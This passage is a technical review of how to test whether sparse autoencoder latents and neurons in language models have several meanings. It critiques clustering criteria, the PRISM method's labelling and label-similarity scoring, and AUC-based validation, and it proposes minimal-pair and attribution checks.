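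*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites earlier reports that the gap statistic tends to find too many clusters, and that it can fail when clusters differ in density. A latent's clusters could easily differ in density, for example if one sense is a fixed legal phrase and another is a broad theme. One proposed remedy is to draw the reference data from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, which lowers the benchmark for data on a line from 75% to 64%.

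*Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) notes that the gap statistic procedure returns a value of $k$ but no p-value, so the result doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. Plotting the whole gap curve is useful because it shows whether $\mathrm{Gap}(1)$ and $\mathrm{Gap}(2)$ are almost equal.

### Stability under resampling

A stability test checks whether the same clusters appear in different samples. The investigator randomly splits the contexts into two halves, clusters each half with the same $k$, and assigns each context in the first half to the nearest cluster centre from the second. If the clusters are stable, contexts that shared a cluster originally still share one after the reassignment. Repeating this over many random splits gives an average agreement for each $k$.

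With one cluster, all the contexts are always together, so the agreement is perfect and choosing the most stable $k$ would always give one. Investigators therefore often start at two, which makes it impossible to find a single cluster. A better rule is to take the largest $k$ whose agreement exceeds a set level, such as 0.8. One cluster always passes, so this rule gives $k = 1$ when no larger $k$ passes.

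High agreement shows only that the cut is repeatable. If k-means cuts each of two independent samples of 500 contexts from the same normal distribution in two, both cuts fall close to the mean, and only about 3% of contexts change sides. The same happens with any group that is much longer in one direction than in the others, because k-means keeps cutting it across the middle. A round group in many dimensions has no longest direction, so the cuts differ from sample to sample and the test correctly rejects them. The test can also reject real but rare senses. A sense with 20 contexts has about 10 in each half, which may be too few to form a cluster every time.

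Stability is more useful for discarding clusters than for confirming them. Clusters that disappear when the sample changes shouldn't get a label, and those that persist need further evidence before they get one.

### Comparison with a null sample

An investigator can compare any score, such as the silhouette, with its value on a null sample, which resembles the real contexts but has no groups. The gap statistic is one such comparison. The simplest null sample comes from one normal distribution with the same mean, variances and correlations as the real vectors. It must go through the same clustering and the same search over $k$, since searching for the best score raises the score of random data too. The real contexts have a 1% probability of scoring higher than all of 99 null samples by chance. If they score no higher than a typical null sample, the answer is one cluster.

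Huang and Wu made this kind of comparison for their 24-dimensional Toki Pona word vectors. Their two models reached silhouettes of 0.261 and 0.267, which would count as weak by the rule of thumb. They then clustered 108 random points from a normal distribution in the same way, 30 times, and got a mean silhouette of 0.166 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The real scores are about eight standard deviations above the random mean, so a silhouette of 0.26 in 24 dimensions can be better evidence of structure than 0.55 in one dimension.

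Comparing word vectors with a null sample is more useful when the sample closely matches how the vectors are spread. Huang and Wu describe their null sample only as a random normal distribution. If it varied equally in every direction while the word vectors vary mainly along a few, the word vectors could score higher even if they contained no groups.

Even a well-matched null sample can't prevent false splits by subject. The corrected-figures latent's three subjects form separate groups in a sentence embedding, so the gap statistic and the null comparison could both strongly support three clusters. Both methods count groups in the embedding, and there may be fewer senses than groups.

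A null sample of real text could help catch this. For each activating context, the investigator takes another passage from the same document on which the latent doesn't fire, and clusters these passages separately. If they fall into the same groups with a similar silhouette, the documents' subjects are enough to explain the clusters, and the clusters alone are no evidence that the latent has two senses. It may still have two, because a latent that fires on tennis and on olive oil would show the same pattern. This proposed control has not yet been tested on latents.

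### Scores that reward many clusters or only one

Word sense induction suggests how such choices work on text, because annotators have already determined the senses of each word. *SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) compared 26 systems on 50 nouns and 50 verbs with an average of 3.79 senses. The two scores it used that need no further training ranked the systems in almost opposite orders.

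The V-measure, which the previous section introduced, combines homogeneity $h$ (one sense per cluster) with completeness $c$ (one cluster per sense):

$$h=1-\frac{H(S\mid K)}{H(S)},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(K\mid S)}{H(K)},\qquad V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}.$$

$H(S)$ is the entropy of the senses, which measures how uncertain the sense of a random occurrence is. $H(S\mid K)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the occurrence's cluster. $H(K)$ and $H(K\mid S)$ are the same quantities with senses and clusters swapped.

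The paired F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed over pairs of occurrences. Precision is the share of pairs in the same cluster that also have the same sense, and recall is the share of pairs with the same sense that are also in the same cluster.

The table shows some of the systems with two trivial answers. Pedersen (2010) supplied the random answer after the competition, in *Duluth-WSI*. Both scores are percentages.

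| Answer | Clusters per word | V-measure | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occurrences in one cluster | 1 | 0 | 63.5 |
| Duluth-WSI-SVD-Gap | 1.02 | 0 | 63.3 |
| Duluth-WSI | 4.15 | 9.0 | 41.1 |
| Hermit | 10.78 | 16.2 | 26.7 |
| Random assignment to 50 clusters | up to 50 | 23.2 | 2.3 |

Hermit had the highest V-measure of any system, but randomly assigning occurrences to 50 clusters scored much higher. The competition had about 89 test occurrences per word, so each of the 50 random clusters held fewer than two on average. A cluster that small often contains a single sense by chance, which raises homogeneity.

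The paired F-score gives random answers low scores, but no system scored higher than a single cluster containing every context. A single cluster does well because one sense usually dominates. If a word has two senses with shares of 80% and 20%, putting everything in one cluster gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.68, for a score of 0.81. A system has to separate the senses quite accurately to do better. Pedersen concludes that assuming one sense per word would have been more effective than using any system's clusters.

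In PRISM, the best label's AUC is highest with ten clusters, the most that Kopf and colleagues tried, while the mean AUC is highest with one. Someone who reports only one of these scores can make a case for almost any number of clusters. Pedersen's minimum requirement for a score is that it clearly separate random answers from real ones. For latents, this means also reporting the score of a random grouping with the same $k$.

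A method can find about the right number of clusters and still group the contexts poorly. Duluth-WSI averaged 4.15 clusters per word, close to the true average of 3.79, but its paired F-score was 22 points below that of putting all of a word's contexts in one cluster. In the same competition, Pedersen entered six systems that chose the number of clusters with an adapted version of the gap statistic. They averaged between 1.02 and 2.42 clusters per word, well below the true average, which is consistent with the gap statistic's tendency to miss small groups.

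It makes sense to search with more clusters than the latent is likely to have senses, because a rare sense often gets its own cluster only after the main cluster has been split. PRISM's five clusters are reasonable for that purpose. The number of senses reported should be one by default, and each additional sense needs evidence beyond the algorithm having returned a cluster for it.

### Continuous ranges

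Some latents have no correct number of clusters. The latent that fires on any mention of a person's age is an example if its contexts are spread evenly along a line from newborns to centenarians. Dividing the line into $k$ equal parts leaves $1/k^2$ of the variance unexplained, which is 25% for two clusters, 11% for three and 4% for five. Each extra cluster describes the ages a little more precisely, but no value of $k$ marks where real groups end and arbitrary ones begin.

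The methods disagree about this latent. The average silhouette is highest for two clusters, which split at age 50. It is 0.63 for two, 0.59 for three, 0.57 for four and 0.56 for five. With an evenly spread reference, the gap statistic gives one cluster, because the real data look exactly like the reference data. With a normal reference, which is the remedy for clusters of unequal density, the gap keeps growing as $k$ increases, but by less each time. The procedure then stops only when the growth is less than the sampling error. A larger sample has a smaller error, so collecting more contexts of the same latent would produce more clusters.

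Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such ranges are common inside language models. They wrote sentences from templates in which only one value changed, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a day of the week, and plotted the activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors formed smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, on which similar values lay close together. Colours, for example, formed a bowl-shaped surface ordered by hue and lightness. When they moved the model's activation gradually from the centre of the Wednesday examples to the centre of the Thursday ones, the probabilities of the model's next words also changed gradually. This suggests that the model uses the positions in between and that they are not just an effect of the plot.

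These curves are in the model's activations, and an SAE can divide them among its latents in different ways. A small group of latents may cover a whole curve together, each active along all of it at varying strength. Or each latent may respond to one stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They found a mixture of the two, with some stretches divided more finely than necessary and others covered by several latents at once. A latent might fire on all ages or only on those from 30 to 45, and in both cases its contexts form a range. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects a single latent from such a group may find no meaning in it, or a spurious one.

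Clear clusters can also occur on a continuous structure, as with days of the week. Text contains only seven weekday names, so a latent that fires on all of them could have seven tight groups of contexts, and all the methods in this section might return seven clusters. "Days of the week" would still describe the latent better than seven separate labels.

If the clusters seem to lie along a range, the investigator can plot how strongly the latent fires at each value instead of counting clusters. Bhalla and colleagues make such plots for SAE latents and call them tuning curves, a term from neuroscience. For the age latent, the investigator would write the same sentence with every age from 0 to 100 and plot the activation strength. A curve that stays above zero throughout supports one label for the whole range, perhaps with a note of where it peaks. If the curve has separate peaks for infants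 and pensioners and is zero in between, two labels describe the latent better than one.

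## Labelling the clusters and scoring how far they differ

After clustering the contexts, PRISM labels each cluster and measures how similar the labels are. Either step can mislead even when the clustering is sound, because a bad label can make similar clusters look different or different ones look the same.

### PRISM's labelling step

For each cluster, Kopf and colleagues show the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation to Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They put square brackets around tokens whose activation is positive and above the 90th percentile for that excerpt. The prompt starts with a list of the bracketed tokens and their activation values, followed by the excerpts. They ask the model to pay special attention to the brackets and describe the common pattern in a short phrase.

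The 90th-percentile rule affects neurons and latents differently. A neuron has some activation on practically every token, so about 51 tokens in a 512-token excerpt lie above the 90th percentile. Even if the neuron responds strongly to a single word, some 50 other tokens can get brackets. Twenty excerpts may then contain about 1,000 bracketed tokens, most of them irrelevant. An SAE latent is usually zero on more than 90% of an excerpt's tokens, so the 90th percentile is zero and every token on which the latent fires gets brackets, however weak the activation. Bracketing only tokens with activations above half of the excerpt's maximum would reduce both problems.

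The labelling model receives one cluster at a time, without the other clusters or any text on which the unit is inactive, so it can't check whether its label would fit those equally well.

In the first version of their paper, Kopf and colleagues reported that smaller models wrote poor or generic labels. They later repeated the labelling of GPT-2 XL neurons with three openly available models. Labels from Qwen3 32B predicted firing as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro's, with an AUC of 0.85 for the best label and 0.65 on average. Phi-4 reached 0.82 and 0.61, and DeepSeek R1 reached 0.79 and 0.61. These alternatives are useful because Gemini 1.5 Pro was deprecated by the end of the project, as the published paper notes. However, the comparison measured only how well the labels predict firing, and using a different labelling model could still change how similar the labels are to one another.

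### Vague labels and lists

The prompt tells the model to look for "overarching concepts" and not to list the bracketed words, quote from the texts or write a full sentence. It doesn't mention that the excerpts may have nothing in common. If the model finds no specific pattern, it can still produce a label by choosing a phrase broad enough to cover every excerpt or by listing the excerpts' subjects.

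Some labels in the paper's appendix are very broad. "Personal updates" and "Products or services with descriptions and/or characteristics", both for GPT-2 XL neurons, would fit a large part of the web. Other labels list seemingly unrelated topics. One for a latent in GPT-2 small begins with teriyaki chicken, a type of sedan and art pieces featuring wood, and later includes leggings and plumbing services. Another, for a GPT-2 XL neuron, includes the health benefits of avocado, the identification of reptile parasites and baking trout.

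A list like this is a reason to reread the excerpts. The cluster may be a collection of leftovers, since k-means assigns every excerpt to a cluster. The excerpts may also share a spelling pattern or punctuation mark that the model missed while describing their subjects. Sometimes a list is correct, as with the earlier label about IBM and cystic fibrosis.

The ban on quotation works poorly for latents that respond to particular strings of letters. The latent that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford" needs a label that quotes "sta", and searching for an overarching concept makes that label less likely. Some of the most specific labels in the appendix break the rule, including one about the conjunction "So" at the start of a sentence and one about questions with the auxiliary "does".

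The prompt could easily allow quotations and accept "no common pattern" as an answer. It could also include a few excerpts from the other clusters, and some on which the unit is inactive, and ask for a label that excludes them. Kopf and colleagues don't test these changes. If a latent has only one sense, asking how its clusters differ may lead the model to describe their subjects.

People's labels for a cluster don't necessarily match the model's. In the first version of the paper, a co-author labelled the clusters of six units without seeing the model's labels. For a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the co-author's labels included "separation" and "encryption", while the model's included "recollection" and "personal experiences". Both sets of labels included special occasions and US presidents. The model's labels were generally wordier and gave more of the context.

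### The label similarity score

To measure how far the labels differ, Kopf and colleagues turn each label $s_i$ into a vector $e(s_i)$ with a sentence-embedding model and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. For $k$ labels, the label similarity score is

$$S=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(e(s_i),\,e(s_j)\big).$$

PRISM's polysemanticity score is based on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of labels, so five labels give ten pairs. Despite the name, a high score means that the labels are alike and the unit is supposedly monosemantic. There is no cut-off below which a unit counts as polysemantic. Embeddings of unrelated phrases often have a cosine similarity well above zero, so a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated labels.

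The score depends only on the text of the labels, not on the activations or the size of the clusters, so a label based on 30 excerpts counts as much as one based on 600. PRISM also uses the same embedding model to cluster the excerpts and to compare the labels. If two clusters are far apart in that embedding because their subjects differ, labels that name those subjects will tend to be far apart too, so a false split by subject is likely to get a low score.

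#### What the average conceals

Suppose four of a latent's five labels are nearly identical and the fifth is unrelated to them. The four similar labels form six pairs, each with a similarity of 0.9, and the fifth label forms four pairs with a similarity of 0.2. The average is

$$\frac{6\times 0.9+4\times 0.2}{10}=0.62.$$

Five mildly related labels, with a similarity of 0.62 for every pair, get the same score. The table also includes a latent whose clusters split more evenly between two senses.

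| Labels | Similarity of the pairs | Average | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nearly identical, one unrelated | six at 0.9, four at 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| All mildly related | ten at 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Three for one sense, two for another | four at 0.9, six at 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The latents in the first and last rows both have two unrelated senses. Their scores differ only because the clustering gave the second sense one cluster for one latent and two for the other. In Kopf and colleagues' plot of average scores by model and layer, the axis runs from 0.35 to 0.65, so a latent with an unrelated second sense could score near the top of that range.

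The problem gets worse with more clusters. If one label is unrelated to all the others, it is part of $k-1$ of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is a share of $2/k$. With the same similarities as before, the score is

$$S=0.9-\frac{1.4}{k},$$

or 0.20 for two clusters, 0.62 for five and 0.76 for ten. The latent's behaviour is the same each time. A large $k$ helps a rare sense get its own cluster, but it also makes that cluster count for less in the average. Scores from studies that used different numbers of clusters aren't comparable for the same reason.

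Reporting the lowest pairwise similarity along with the average solves much of this, since the lowest is 0.20 for the latents with two senses and 0.62 for the one without. But a single bad label, such as a list given to an incoherent cluster, can make the minimum very low, and this becomes more likely with more labels. The full table of similarities is safer and, with five labels, contains only ten numbers. A block of high values with one low row suggests a separate sense or a bad label, and reading the excerpts behind that row should show which. Middling values throughout the table suggest related sub-senses, a continuous range or vague labels.

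Gupta and Kumar, in *DPMI*, score each neuron without using label text. They fit a mixture of normal distributions, let the data determine the number of components, and combine that number with how far apart the components are. On a toy benchmark, the score's rank correlation with the known degree of polysemanticity was 0.755, higher than for seven other measures. The wording of labels can't distort a score of this kind, but the score could still count three subjects as three components if the data separate by subject.

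### Comparison with randomly assigned labels

To check that the score reflects something about the unit, Kopf and colleagues recomputed it after replacing each unit's labels with five random ones that PRISM had written for other units. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope, the random labels were clearly less similar to each other than a unit's own labels were.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the exception. Its neurons scored low in all three layers, often close to the scores of random labels. The paper reports the general result in its main text but mentions this exception only in the appendix.

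A low similarity score between a neuron's labels is evidence of several senses only if the individual labels are accurate. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the labels of Llama's neurons are probably more diverse than those of other models, which is true but doesn't establish that the neurons have more senses. The labels would also differ as much as random ones if the labelling model found no pattern and described whatever the excerpts happened to be about. The labels' low accuracy supports this explanation. Their mean AUC was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.55, so the average label predicted firing no better than chance. The best of each neuron's five labels reached 0.71, but choosing the best of five raises the score by luck, as the GPT-2 XL controls showed.

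The random sets also provide a reference point for single units. An investigator can draw 1,000 random sets of five labels from the same model and see where the real set's score falls among theirs. A latent that scores no higher than a typical random set has either unrelated senses or uninformative labels. This comparison is more meaningful than a fixed threshold, which would depend on the embedding model and label style.

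### The study with seven participants

Kopf and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement. They chose eight units as representative and gave seven participants the five clusters PRISM had formed for each unit. Participants saw the clusters in the same format as the labelling model, with a summary of the highlighted tokens and their activations followed by the tokens in context. They wrote a label for each of the 40 clusters. After every fifth label, they rated how similar the clusters' meanings were on an 11-point scale, which Kopf and colleagues converted to a range from 0 to 1.

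For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score was 0.38. Both scores were high for the Gemma Scope latent whose labels all refer to time. Kopf and colleagues describe the overall agreement between human ratings and PRISM scores as strong and consistent, but in the text they report neither a correlation coefficient nor a measure of agreement among the participants.

With eight units, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.96. Averaging the ratings of seven participants makes each unit's rating more reliable, but the 56 ratings aren't 56 independent tests of the score because they cover only eight units. Narrowing the interval to between 0.67 and 0.88 would take about 50 units.

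The correlation also depends on which units were chosen. Suppose four of the eight had clearly diverse labels and four had clearly similar ones, with the two groups four within-group standard deviations apart on both scales. The expected correlation would be about 0.8 even if the score couldn't rank the units within either group. The study can therefore show that the score separates obvious cases, but not that a unit at 0.45 is more polysemantic than one at 0.55.

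The instructions may also have increased the agreement. They include a worked example that gives a 6 out of 10 to a set in which three labels mention exclusivity, one is about durations and the last is a list ranging from intelligence gathering to the greeting "hi". Participants learned from this that an unrelated label should lower the rating only moderately, much as it lowers an average over pairs. Without the example, some might have given a lower rating because one label didn't belong.

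A larger study with the same design still wouldn't test the clustering, because the design gives participants clusters that PRISM has already made. If they were given the corrected-figures latent split into football, medicine and public spending, they might well write three different labels and rate them as dissimilar. The score would also be low, so it would agree with the participants' ratings even though the split was false. A more informative study would give participants the same excerpts unsorted, along with some on which the unit doesn't fire, and ask them how many separate conditions explain the firing.

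### Why Gemma Scope latents had the most similar labels

Kopf and colleagues applied the score to neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and to SAE latents from GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope. They used 20 units from each of three layers, or 60 per model (59 for GPT-2 small). Gemma Scope latents had the most similar labels in each of the early, middle and late layers. The score did not consistently rise or fall with depth in any model.

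The result may mean that these latents are cleaner, as SAE training intends. Kopf and colleagues still presented it as high monosemanticity in slides from 2026, and at least some Gemma Scope latents, such as the one for time, fit that description.

The labels may instead be similar because they are generic. Five labels about products or services will get a high similarity score whether or not the latent has anything to do with products. The accuracy results make this a serious possibility, because the Gemma Scope latents, which look the most monosemantic by label similarity, also had the least accurate labels of the four unit types. The labels' mean AUC was 0.43, with a confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.46, which is entirely below chance. Texts written to match the labels tended to activate the latents less than random texts did.

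The random-label check rules out the most extreme version of this explanation, in which every Gemma Scope latent has the same generic label. Five labels from different latents would then be as similar as five from one latent, and they weren't. But each latent could still have its own vague theme, such as commerce for one and personal anecdotes for another. Labels would then be similar within a latent and different between latents, without any of them being accurate.

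The comparison doesn't support a general claim about SAEs either, because both neuron types come from different models than the latents. A difference between the groups could be due to the model, the layer or the type of unit. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) observe that no earlier quantitative study had compared the activation distributions of SAEs with those of their own base models, and designed a separability score to do so. An equivalent study of label similarity would label neurons and latents from the same layer of Gemma 2 in the same way, discard labels that fail an accuracy test, and compare how far each group's scores exceed those of its own random sets.

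## Testing whether separate clusters are separate meanings

Clusters, labels and label similarity all come from the same sample of texts, so they can't establish that a latent has several senses. Testing predictions about something outside the sample gives better evidence. If the senses are real, the latent should fire on new texts that fit any of the labels and stay inactive on texts that share only a cluster's subject. Its behaviour inside the model may also differ between clusters.

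### New texts written from the labels

Kopf and colleagues test each PRISM label by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro for ten new texts that include the concept it names. They run these through the model, along with 1,000 control texts from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written articles and stories. They average the unit's activation over each text, up to 512 tokens, which gives a set of control values $A_0$ and a set of values $A_1$ for the generated texts. The AUC is

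$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 if the generated text has the higher value and 0 otherwise. There are 10,000 pairs of one control and one generated text, and an AUC of 0.85 means that the generated text wins 8,500 of them. The second measure is the mean activation difference,

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\mathrm{sd}(A_0)},$$

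which states how many standard deviations of the control values separate the two averages.

The table compares PRISM with older methods that give each unit a single label. For GPT-2 XL, the older method is GPT-Explain, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. For the other models, it is Output-Centric, which also uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

| Units | AUC, older method | Mean AUC, PRISM | Best AUC, PRISM | Best MAD, PRISM |
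|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 6.01 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 5.26 |

The labels work fairly well for GPT-2 XL neurons, even allowing for the luck in picking the best of five. For both kinds of SAE latent, the best label scores close to chance. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than latents. But latents could also score this low with good labels if the test is poorly suited to them.

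The AUC formula uses a strict inequality, so it counts ties as zero. Neuron activations almost never tie, but a sparse latent can be exactly zero on many texts. Suppose a latent is inactive on 40% of the generated texts and 40% of the controls. Then 16% of the pairs are ties, and a useless label scores 0.42 instead of 0.5. If the published scores follow the formula, the Gemma Scope mean of 0.43 may therefore be no worse than chance. The formula also lowers the scores of good labels. If a latent fires on six of the ten generated texts and on no control, its AUC is 0.60 by this formula but 0.80 when ties count as half, as is usual.

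Averaging over 512 tokens can hide a latent's response if the latent also fires weakly on ordinary text, because many weak firings in a control can outweigh one strong firing in a generated text. Scoring each text by its most active token would avoid this. If the latent never fires on the controls, averaging does not hide the response, because a single firing gives a generated text a higher average than every control.

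The length of the texts causes another difficulty. The prompt specifies 512 words, which is usually more than 512 tokens, so a concept that appears only near the end may be cut off. A latent that responds to a particular phrase may also not activate on a long essay about the phrase's general theme.

The MAD has the opposite weakness: it can be very large for a latent that rarely fires. If one control text out of 1,000 has an average activation of 0.02 and the others have zero, the standard deviation is only about 0.0006. If ten generated texts also average 0.02 each, their MAD is about 32. This helps explain why the best labels for latents have a higher MAD than the best labels for neurons despite a lower AUC, and why MAD scores vary so much, with a standard deviation of 41 for GPT-2 small latents.

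The test probably accounts for some of the low AUC scores. Output-Centric generates its labels differently, yet its scores on the same latents are also close to chance. Paulo and colleagues' labels for SAE latents reached a median detection accuracy of about 0.75, though on other latents and with real excerpts of 32 tokens. Neither comparison proves that the test lowers the scores, because the latents in this benchmark may be hard to label. Rescoring the existing texts with the most active token and half credit for ties would take little work.

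The result also depends on which model writes the texts. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best label's AUC fell from 0.85 with Gemini to 0.71 with DeepSeek R1, 0.61 with Phi-4 and 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. The fall to 0.58 removes most of the evidence that the labels predict firing, although Kopf and colleagues call the new scores slightly lower and correctly stress that PRISM still beats GPT-Explain. Gemini also wrote the labels, so it may be unusually good at writing texts that match them. An investigator should use at least two models to write the texts, ideally excluding the one that wrote the labels.

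Ten texts are too few to judge a single label. With no ties, the AUC of a useless label has a standard error of about 0.09, so any score from 0.32 to 0.68 is compatible with chance. With 100 texts, that range is 0.44 to 0.56.

Even when both labels pass, the latent may have only one meaning. The investigator therefore needs a third set of texts that fit a broader description but neither label. For the invented latent that fires on string instruments and drums, these could be texts about flutes and trumpets.

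### Minimal pairs

Generated texts differ from controls in many ways, so a high AUC doesn't identify what the latent responds to. Minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, can help isolate it. For a given cluster, the investigator can change the topic while keeping the words that seem to trigger the latent, then remove those words while keeping the topic.

For the corrected-figures latent, five short sentences show whether football and medicine are separate senses.

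| Sentence | If the latent fires on corrections | If football and medicine are separate senses |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd was not 40 but 45. | fires | fires |
| The crowd was 45. | inactive | fires |
| The dose is not 40 but 45 mg. | fires | fires |
| The dose is 45 mg. | inactive | fires |
| The comet is not 40 but 45 years old. | fires | inactive |

The last sentence matters because its subject is in neither cluster. Without it, the investigator couldn't rule out a latent that fires on corrections only in football and medicine. Such a latent would be inactive on the second, fourth and fifth sentences, and it would respond to the subject as well as the correction. Similarly, tests of the latent that fires on "space" in texts about rockets and dentistry should swap those two topics and also include a sentence about parking that uses "space" and a sentence about teeth that uses "gap" instead.

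In a left-to-right model, the sentences in a pair must differ at or before the token where the latent fires. The investigator should also record the latent's pre-activation, to distinguish a sentence that just fails to activate the latent from one that is nowhere near doing so. A single pair can mislead, because replacing a word may also change how the sentence is split into tokens or make it sound odd. If increases and decreases were equally likely, ten pairs from different source texts would all change in the predicted direction about once in 1,000 tries.

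No published study appears to have used minimal pairs to check the clusters of an SAE latent, but two have used related checks. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found latents whose values follow the distance from the start of a paragraph. Inserting extra line breaks into a text did not affect these values, which suggests that the latents track real paragraph breaks rather than the newline character.

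The other check removes the context altogether. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one of the model's layers from its input. Its method, WeightLens, uses the weights to guess which tokens activate a latent, then runs the model to confirm that they do so regardless of context. If a latent fires on "space" alone, clusters that separate rockets from dentistry are probably a false split. But the method worked for only 59% of the latents in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the others depend on context, so testing them requires whole sentences.

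### What drives the latent in each cluster

Two clusters may also differ in which parts of the model activate the latent. For image models, *PURE* measures the contribution of neuron $i$ in the layer below to neuron $k$ as

$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

A lower neuron's contribution to neuron $k$ is its activation multiplied by the rate at which neuron $k$'s activation changes with it. The method computes these contributions for the 100 images that most activate neuron $k$, then uses them to group the images with k-means. In the image classifier ResNet-101, the resulting groups were more distinct than groups based on the layer's full activations, as measured by image embeddings from a separate model, CLIP.

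*PURE* also describes a false split by CLIP. One neuron responds to both toy windmills and dogs, apparently because windmill blades and dogs' ears are triangular. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills because they are different objects, although the neuron seems to respond to the same shape in both. This is like dividing corrected figures by subject. It also weakens the evaluation, since a method that correctly kept these images together would score worse under CLIP. Contributions can also produce false splits. For two other neurons, pictures of a single class, such as lacewings, had such similar contributions that they formed a separate group.

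Golimblevskaia and colleagues brought this approach to text with a second method, CircuitLens. For each activating text, they list the earlier latents and attention heads that contribute significantly to the latent's activation. They then discard contributors that appear in too few of the texts. The similarity of two texts with contributor sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ is

$$J=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|},$$

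the share of all their contributors that they have in common. If one text has four contributors, the other has three, and two appear in both, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. A density-based clustering method then groups the texts.

In Gemma-2-2B, this produced an average of 1.05 clusters per latent in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Several clusters may share one meaning, so these averages should not be read as numbers of meanings. One latent in layer 12 had several clusters that each looked coherent, but its activations alone showed no general pattern. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues kept only the tokens that contributed through attention, they found that the latent fires on things the text has already named or marks with words such as "the", "this" or "former". One description therefore seems to cover all the clusters. They note that their method finds sub-circuits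 as well as main circuits, and that its settings need more work to avoid too many fragments.

A latent's activation can have different causes in two contexts and still have the same meaning in both. For example, a latent for Paris might be activated by a mention of the Eiffel Tower in one text and by "the capital of France" in another. Different meanings can also share a cause, since an earlier latent that already mixes two concepts can pass both to a later latent by the same route. Evidence about inputs is most useful when it agrees with results from minimal pairs.

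Attribution is also only an estimate, because it holds the model's attention patterns fixed. A direct intervention would be more convincing: the investigator could remove the main contributors for one cluster, check whether the latent stops firing on that cluster but still fires on the other, and then repeat the test with the clusters swapped. CircuitLens works on transcoders, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues leave extending it to SAEs for future work.

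### What changes without the latent

Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero and letting the model continue. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to conclude that a latent does two different jobs just because ablating it affects the next word differently in two clusters.

They ablated the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's logits changed each time. The logits are the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Their comparison is

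$$\Delta^{(c)}=\phi\big(\hat h^{(c)}_{\text{without }j}\big)-\phi\big(\bar h^{(c)}\big),$$

where $\bar h^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector in context $c$, $\hat h^{(c)}_{\text{without }j}$ is the same reconstruction without latent $j$, and $\phi$ is the rest of the model, up to the logits. They start from the reconstruction and not from the original vector, so that the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't get mixed up with the latent's effect.

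Hoang and colleagues studied latents from three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents, and found that few had an effect in one consistent direction. They distinguish latents tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, from latents that support an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying an earlier word. The first kind more often had organized effects, though usually spread over several directions, while the second kind mostly had diffuse effects. This makes sense because a latent that helps copy "enlarged" in one text and "harbour" in another does the same job but affects different words. The latents came from a few chosen tasks, and only 4 to 78 qualified for each of the three pure copying and rule tasks, so the result may not apply to latents in general.

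A difference between two clusters therefore means little until the investigator compares it with the differences inside each cluster. If the latent's effects have an average cosine similarity of 0.30 within clusters and 0.28 between them, the clusters explain almost none of the variation in those effects. Averages of 0.70 and 0.10 would be more interesting, but they wouldn't prove that the latent has two senses, because a latent with one role can affect football words in football reports and drug names in leaflets.

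Similar ablation effects across clusters are also weak evidence of a single sense. Removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, regardless of what made the latent fire. In a late layer, few layers remain to turn that direction into different effects, so even a latent that fires on both cheeses and printer errors could have similar effects in both clusters. Ablation can show whether the latent affects the model's output, but it is the least informative of these tests for counting senses.

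### Tracing the clusters in a larger dictionary

Where a small SAE has one latent for a broad concept, a larger SAE trained on the same layer may have several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Foote found that some neurons in GPT-2 small have several related behaviours, and suggested, but didn't test, that clustering the contexts of an SAE latent might predict whether it will split in a larger SAE.

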